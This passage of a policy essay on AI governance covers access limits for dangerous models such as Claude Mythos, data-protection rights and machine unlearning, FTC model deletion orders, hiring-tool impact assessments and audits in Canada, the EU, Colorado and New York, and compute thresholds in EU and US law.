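The first two are close to Narechania and Sitaraman's plan. The third goes further, and could hurt the independent developers that the first is meant to protect. An independent lab that could not sell a chatbot or a coding tool would depend on other companies, including competitors, to reach customers.

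AI Now also suggests barring the largest technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres. Read literally, this would stop Amazon from owning the buildings whose computers it rents out. AI Now presents these as possibilities rather than a draft law, so a legislator would still have to choose among them. AI Now also wants clear rules, set in advance, against companies favouring their own products.

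### When a lab chooses its customers

Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that the debate over AI regulation has largely been about safety and has neglected market structure. Antimonopoly proposals, in turn, partly neglect safety. Sitaraman and Narechania would extend equal-access rules to foundation models so that application developers could rely on them. But a duty to serve everyone on equal terms would forbid the first step of *staged release*, in which a lab that thinks its model is dangerous gives it to a few vetted partners first and widens access later.

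Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity firms but not to the public, because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). Partners could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in the first two months. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

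Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, that the project may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security company CrowdStrike, but smaller security firms were not among them. Google could secure its browser before competing browser makers had the same chance. Singh warns that a court might see a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly deny something to others, and condemn it under the *per se rule*, without weighing the justification.

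The argument is weakest on Section 1's requirement of an agreement. The partners agreed to share information, but Singh does not show that they had any say in whom Anthropic left out. If Anthropic alone chose its customers, the case would fall under Section 2, where US courts seldom require a company to deal with anyone. A Section 1 challenge to the information-sharing is more plausible. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later let partners pass their findings to other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, which reduced that concern.

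The project still gave large companies an advantage. Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, received the model in the first round, but Oracle, which also sells cloud computing, did not. This need not have been favouritism, since Microsoft, which owns a large share of OpenAI, also received it. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of its partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours companies that already have the most users.

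In Europe, whether a company had to share a product would depend on why it had built it. If the product was only for the company's own use, the European Commission's guidelines require sharing only when rivals cannot do without the product and a refusal would eliminate all effective competition from the company that asked. If the product was built for others to use, turning some of them away can be illegal under a looser test. This distinction comes from a 2025 ruling about Google's Android Auto. *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto* (Stylianou, 2026) suggests that the court may have moved too far and too fast. Anthropic builds models to sell, so the looser test would probably apply if a regulator could first prove that Anthropic was dominant.

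### Fair access with a security exception

A rule could reconcile the two aims by making equal access the default and allowing a narrow exception. A developer would have to sell its model to any customer on published terms. It could withhold an ability that tests showed to be dangerous, but only from customers who could not show they would use it safely, and only while withholding it still reduced the danger.

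The developer should have to prove the danger. The Commission's guidelines already put this burden on a dominant company that excludes others on public safety grounds. The company must provide convincing evidence, not vague or theoretical claims, and may not use the public interest as a pretext. The thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview found would be strong evidence. Singh gives a reason to insist on such proof: OpenAI once held back an early model, GPT-2, as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the release.

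The exception should also cover no more than the danger requires. Anthropic's later releases show how this could work. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Fortune, 2026). *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, explains that the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. The public version refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to a less capable model. A developer that can separate out a dangerous ability has little reason to deny customers the rest of the model.

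The criteria for vetted access would have to apply equally to the developer's investors and its rivals. The conditions Judge Mehta set for Google's rivals offer a precedent. A small security company that passed the same checks as CrowdStrike would get the same access. But each new user is another target from which thieves could steal access, so a regulator might reasonably let the developer admit applicants in stages, as long as the developer did not admit its commercial allies first.

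Any such exception should also be short, and the developer should have to renew it with new evidence, so that a temporary safeguard doesn't become a permanent advantage. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Once anyone can get a similar model elsewhere, keeping one company's version from its rivals no longer protects anyone.

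Someone outside the company would have to judge this. Singh proposes a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. The letter could limit how long partners had exclusive access and what information they exchanged. However, the procedure is voluntary, and antitrust lawyers would need technical help to decide whether a model was dangerous.

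The US government took a more direct role in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved, and that the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become permanent. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both labs, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Government control over access reduces the risk that a lab will favour its investors, but officials could favour their own allies instead. A fair-access rule would therefore have to bind the government as well, with published criteria and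 a right to challenge a refusal.

### Cloud providers that know their customers

Cloud providers could also help to enforce safety rules. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest licences that would require these providers to "know their customers", as banks must. They add that liability for harmful uses could push cloud or model providers to screen customers, though the extra paperwork might make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

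Separation would not remove this kind of oversight. A cloud company learns who its customers are and how much computing they use because it rents machines to them, whether or not it owns a model developer. Separation could also improve the records. When Google trains Gemini on its own servers, it is both supplier and customer, so a check on outside customers misses that training. A separate Gemini company would have to buy computing as an outside customer. Developers might also be more open with a supplier that did not compete with them.

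Separating cloud services from model development would still make suspicious training runs harder to detect, because a company that builds models employs people who can recognise them, while a pure cloud provider might see only hours of machine time. Interoperability also makes it easier for a developer to split a large job among several providers, none of which sees the whole. Regulators could respond by requiring providers to report large customers to one authority, which would combine the records.

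Customer screening conflicts more sharply with the duty to serve all comers, since a provider that screens must be free to refuse some customers. Utility law has long allowed limited exceptions to that duty, and a statute could include security checks among them. The statute would also need to stop a cloud provider with its own model from using those checks to learn a rival's plans or delay the rival's work.

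## Data rights and algorithmic impact assessments

Separation and fair-access rules govern how companies treat one another, while data protection law gives claims to individuals. A job applicant whom a hiring tool has ranked near the bottom, for example, can ask to know what information the tool used, correct any mistakes and have a person review the ranking. Algorithmic impact assessments make the organisation responsible for examining the system, whether or not anyone complains.

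### Claims over personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to use such information, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. Otherwise, it can often rely on its *legitimate interests* if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people the data describes do not outweigh its own.

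A job applicant can ask the employer for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the employer must normally provide it within a month. They can make the employer delete data that it no longer needs or gathered unlawfully. If the employer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using the data, the applicant can object, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Portability, the right to take personal data to another company in a machine-readable form, covers only data that the person provided and that the company used under consent or a contract.

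These rights work reasonably well on an employer's files, where each record has a name on it, but badly on the text that developers collect from the web to train foundation models. Few people know whether a developer has copied a page that mentions them, and the developer usually has no index of names to search. The right to portability rarely applies to this text, because developers mostly rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis rather than consent or contract. Portability is more useful to people changing chatbots, who can take their conversation history with them, though European regulators exclude anything the company has inferred about them from those conversations.

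An objection to training also has to be made in time. In spring 2025 Meta told European users that on 27 May it would start training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and offered a form for objecting. A German consumer organisation asked for an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it four days before the start date, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Users who objected that week could keep their own posts out of the training data, but an objection made a year later could affect only future training.

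### Decisions made by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

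An employer could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A vendor whose ranking determines who gets an interview could be in the same position.

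In 2025 the court also strengthened the right to an explanation. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data were used to produce the result and how. Providing only a formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, a regulator or court must see it and weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

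California's privacy agency has adopted narrower rules, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education and health care. They must notify people before using the technology, explain a decision on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool that works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

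During drafting, the agency limited California's rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it and has authority to change the decision. The rules may therefore miss a score that influences a recruiter who still makes the final choice. The SCHUFA judgment might cover that case.

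### Why a model cannot easily forget

Deleting a row from a database leaves the other rows as they were. Removing a person's influence from a trained model is much harder. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps, and in simplified form each step is

*new weights = old weights − η × g(old weights, x)*

Here *x* is a batch of training examples, *g* is the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on them, and *η* sets the step size. Each step depends on the old weights, which depend on every earlier batch. Removing one person's data would change the step that used it and every later step, so nobody can simply calculate that person's share and subtract it.

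The reliable way to remove data's influence from a trained model is to retrain it from the beginning without that data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed to reduce the retraining by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of the smaller models. With 20 parts, this saves 95 percent of the work for a single request, but 60 requests spread at random would require retraining about 19 of the 20 models. Small models trained on parts of the data also tend to perform worse than one model trained on all of it, so the method is poorly suited to large language models.

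Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but the model may still contain it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models kept 21 percent of the targeted knowledge on average. Compressing the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83 percent.

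A company can instead filter a name out of its chatbot's answers. This keeps ordinary users from seeing the name, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't help once someone else has a copy of them. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some containing personal details. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, reasonably calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once a developer has trained a model on the data.

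Regulators have begun to treat some models themselves as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Regulators may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

### Orders to delete the model

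In the United States, the FTC had already imposed that remedy through *model deletion orders*, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which require a company to destroy a model it built on unlawfully obtained data. Deleting the whole model avoids the problem of unlearning, since no one has to separate the unlawful data from the rest.

The best-known example concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group a user's photos by person. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum later told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. For most users it was already on, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, including a service it sold to other businesses. It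 had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

Everalbum settled in January 2021, and the FTC made the order final that May. The company had to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It paid no fine. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on misused data.

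Losing the models may not have cost Everalbum much. The company had closed its Ever app in 2020 and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest model used no photos from Ever. The burden of a deletion order depends on how much it costs to replace the deleted model, and a company that expects a case has time to build a replacement beforehand.

The FTC has used the remedy several more times, including against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. It also used it against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. These cases involved specialised systems, and no such order is known to have covered a large language model.

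The closest comparison comes from copyright law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful even though keeping a pirated library was not, so the settlement doesn't show what a court would do about a model whose training was itself illegal.

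A court would probably hesitate to order a frontier model destroyed over a small fraction of unlawful training data. Destruction would hurt every customer who had built on the model, and the order could not recall copies of an open-weight model. A more proportionate order would require the developer to leave the data out of its next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. This would be less disruptive than immediate destruction, and a developer that replaces its models often would have little excuse for a long delay.

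### Europe's dispute over training data

While regulators were working out what to do about unlawful training, EU institutions began to reconsider which training should be unlawful. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interests, under certain conditions, to train and operate AI on personal data. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the individual.

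Member states resisted at first. An early draft in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. In April member states opposed the training provision too, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled, but on 21 October 2026 the Council adopted a negotiating position that restored the provision. The position kept the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

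Commentators disagree about how much the new article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that developers already rely on legitimate interests and that the article would mainly give a contested practice a firm legal basis. Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the text as a general permission under which the profits of AI companies would typically outweigh privacy, even for people who have never used their products. The disagreement is over whether a regulator could still weigh the interests of the people concerned in a particular case. If it could, the article would be a modest clarification. If noyb is right, people would be left mainly with the right to object, which the Council kept but which does little good once training is over.

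None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

### A hiring tool in Canada's questionnaire

Individual rights work only if someone knows enough to use them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using an automated system, and to publish the results. The directive first covered only services to the public, but a 2023 amendment extended it to internal matters such as hiring.

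Suppose a department wants a tool that scores résumés and passes the best to a hiring manager. Officials answer about a hundred questions, most of them multiple-choice. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the kind of decision, its effects and the data. The tool would get points because it uses personal information, affects people's income and may be hard to explain. The mitigation questions include whether the department has consulted experts, tested the data for bias and given people a way to challenge the result.

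The department expresses its risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If it has earned at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, it reduces this risk score by 15 percent. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The final score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score (percent) | Expected effects | Who makes the final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | Little or none; brief | The system may | No special approval |
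| II | 26–50 | Moderate; short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75 | High; hard to reverse | A human must | Department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100 | Very high; irreversible | A human must | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

If the résumé tool has a risk score of 58 percent and the department earns 79 percent of the mitigation points, the tool stays at Level III, and a human must make the final decision. One answer about documentation could raise the department's share of the points to 80 percent, which would lower the risk score to 49.3 percent (58 × 0.85) and move the tool to Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision.

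The department also scores itself, which gives it a reason to answer in its own favour. Publication and, from Level II upwards, review by outside experts limit this. The main advantage of the Canadian method is that a high score obliges the department to keep a human in charge.

### The same tool under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications as *high-risk*, a category for systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before they first use such a system. A public employer using a résumé filter would have to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the tool is likely to affect. It would also have to describe the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee the tool, and what it will do if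 something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

The assessment resembles a written justification, which a regulator may later use against the employer. It produces no score, and none of its findings automatically forbids the tool or requires a human decision.

Most private employers do not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a large gap because private companies are the main users of AI hiring tools. Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover a supermarket chain that uses AI to screen thousands of job applicants, though the chain has other duties under the Act, such as human oversight, and will probably need a data protection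 impact assessment under the GDPR.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), published nine days before that date, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The regulation also lets organisations reuse parts of a data protection assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a template questionnaire.

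There is also a grace period, which may matter more than the delay. If a vendor lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change the system as little as possible, even though updates usually make software safer.

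### Colorado drops the assessment

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI and to assess such systems every year. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

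Colorado's new law removes the duty to conduct impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of over-regulation, which also motivated the European delay and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) leaves individuals with a set of rights. An employer must tell applicants that it uses a hiring tool. If it rejects someone after the tool materially influenced the decision, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can have incorrect data corrected and can ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not simply defer to the tool. The bill goes further than California's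 rules in covering tools that influence a human's decision as well as those that replace it.

Enforcement looks weak. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws, and vendors and employers cannot use contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination to each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

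The repeal also ends Colorado's requirement that companies compare results across all applicants. Individual rights cannot replace that comparison, because a rejected applicant can learn about their own case but cannot see whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required that comparison since July 2023. Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor reports an *impact ratio*, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of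 possible discrimination, but the city set no minimum, so an employer may publish a lower ratio and keep using the tool, at the risk of a lawsuit.

Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for them. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

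The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. Some used no automated tool. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, because it applies only to those that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell these cases apart, and the study's title refers to this problem. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

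The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. He called it "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the quality of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 potential violations, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who do not know that a tool has screened them are unlikely to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss the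 employers that disclose the least.

Readers may learn little even from a published audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an auditing firm, list unreliable data and limited coverage of demographic groups among the law's weaknesses. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

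New York's experience is strong evidence against letting employers decide whether an audit law covers them, but weaker evidence about audits themselves, because too few employers published one to measure whether the audits changed hiring. A better law would make every large employer state whether it uses such a tool, so that failing to answer would be a violation. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

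### One model, two employers

An audit of a hiring tool in use can find problems that no test of the model would reveal. Suppose a model's scores for men and for women follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. One employer interviews everyone who scores above the men's average. That includes 50 percent of men and 42 percent of women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Another employer has far more applicants and sets a cutoff that only 5 percent of men pass. About 3.25 percent of women pass it, and the ratio falls to 0.65.

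Both employers use the same model. The second has a worse ratio only because it chose a higher cut-off, which the developer could not have known when testing. This is why Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, valued Local Law 144 for making employers account for how a system treats the actual population of job seekers. In 2026, EU legislators also recognised that a system's users, as well as its developers, can introduce bias. They extended to users a limited permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but did not require them to do so.

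An assessment can also identify problems with a tool that works exactly as its developer intended. A model that predicted which applicants would soon take parental leave could do well on any test of accuracy, yet an employer that rejected people on that basis would be discriminating. A tester would not learn from the model's weights how the employer uses the predictions, whether it obtained the data lawfully, or whether anyone reads the appeals.

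### Dangers with no one to assess

The same focus on use means these tools do little to address dangerous capabilities. A Canadian department begins its assessment when it plans to automate a decision about people. Colorado's duties begin when a system influences such a decision, and they exclude a general chatbot if its maker does not intend it for that purpose and forbids such use. Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws before Anthropic had given it to any outside partner. It was not being used to choose tenants or employees, so an assessor would have found no decisions about people to review.

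Widening the questionnaires would not help much, because the organisations that fill them in mostly use AI models rather than develop them. An employer can describe its applicants and its appeals process, but it cannot test whether a model it reaches only through an API would help someone make biological weapons. It would also usually see the model only after release, by which time thieves could have copied the weights or the model could have caused damage during the developer's own testing. Only the developer can check for these dangers early enough, which is why the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on developers of the largest models.

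## Compute thresholds

Under the AI Act, regulators identify the largest models by how much computation developers used to train them. Regulators would learn more by testing what a model can do, but that requires a finished model. Developers can estimate the computation before training begins because they have to reserve and pay for thousands of chips.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several other reasons for using training computation as the measure. The most important is that it has tracked capability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular patterns in which a model's prediction errors fall as training computation rises, and models that make fewer of these errors tend to be more capable. The measure is also hard to game, because with a given training method a developer cannot cut computation without making the model less capable, whereas it could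 lower the model's score on a particular test without weakening the model much. Cloud companies can confirm the total without seeing the developer's code or data. Computation also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing bill at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at optimistic rental prices.

### Estimating a training run

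For a standard large language model, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

*C ≈ 6ND*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

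A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in US laws.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. If 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, ran at half that speed, they would train the example model in about 53 days. An auditor could therefore compare a developer's figures with its cloud bills.

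The Commission allows an error of 30 percent in the estimate, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the EU threshold. Training compute also depends on the model's design, because a *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters on each token. If the example model kept the same number of parameters but used only a tenth of them on each token, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold.

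Outside checks on developers' compute figures are still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on these figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

### The thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is one criterion for whether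 a model counts as general-purpose.

Developers must count the computation used in the main training run and in any other work to improve the model before deployment. This includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. It also includes generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Developers can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

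A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For the example model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on about 5 trillion more tokens. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large. The rule protects small businesses that adapt a model, but it assumes that small modifications change the risk only slightly, when training on a few specialised documents about pathogens might change it a great deal.

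The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later.

US states use a higher threshold and add a test of company size. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes its fuller duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, instead defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on computation. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier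 AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and uses an identical revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) towards the 10^26 total. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue test by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

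The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests to the federal government. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

| Law | Training computation (FLOP) | Other test | Status, December 2026 |
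|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Developer may rebut; Commission may designate smaller models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for fuller duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for fuller duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked January 2025 |

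### How many models the thresholds cover

No regulator publishes a list of covered models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that about 30 publicly available models had passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and 2 had passed the US threshold of 10^26. They then projected how much computing power the industry would buy and how developers would divide it among large and small models. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above the EU threshold (90 percent interval, 103 to 306) and 81 above the US threshold (45 to 148).

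If the counts grow at a steady percentage rate from their 2025 levels to those medians, about 60 models would be above 10^25 in December 2026 and about 10 above 10^26. Both figures are rough, and the second is especially uncertain because it starts from only two models. The counts may be too low because the forecast's database includes only notable models, but they also include models that developers do not offer in Europe or the United States, which the laws do not cover. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the EU threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

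There are far fewer companies than models, since each company may release several. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American companies at the frontier, which is a reasonable estimate of how many face the fuller duties in California and New York. The revenue test could leave out a start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money before it has much revenue.

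Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the industry. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload steady. However, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could escape scrutiny once a competitor trained a bigger one, even though it would be no safer than before.

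### First filter or false measure

Heim and Koessler treat computation as only an indirect indicator of risk. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. In a simple linear model, three correlations of 0.8 would leave a correlation of only about 0.5 between computation and risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

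They conclude that a compute threshold should be an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine most of the safeguards. A crude measure is acceptable if the duties attached to it are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for registration, which puts little burden on the developer of a harmless model and lets the government know who is building what.

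The best-known critic, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models are not always better. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

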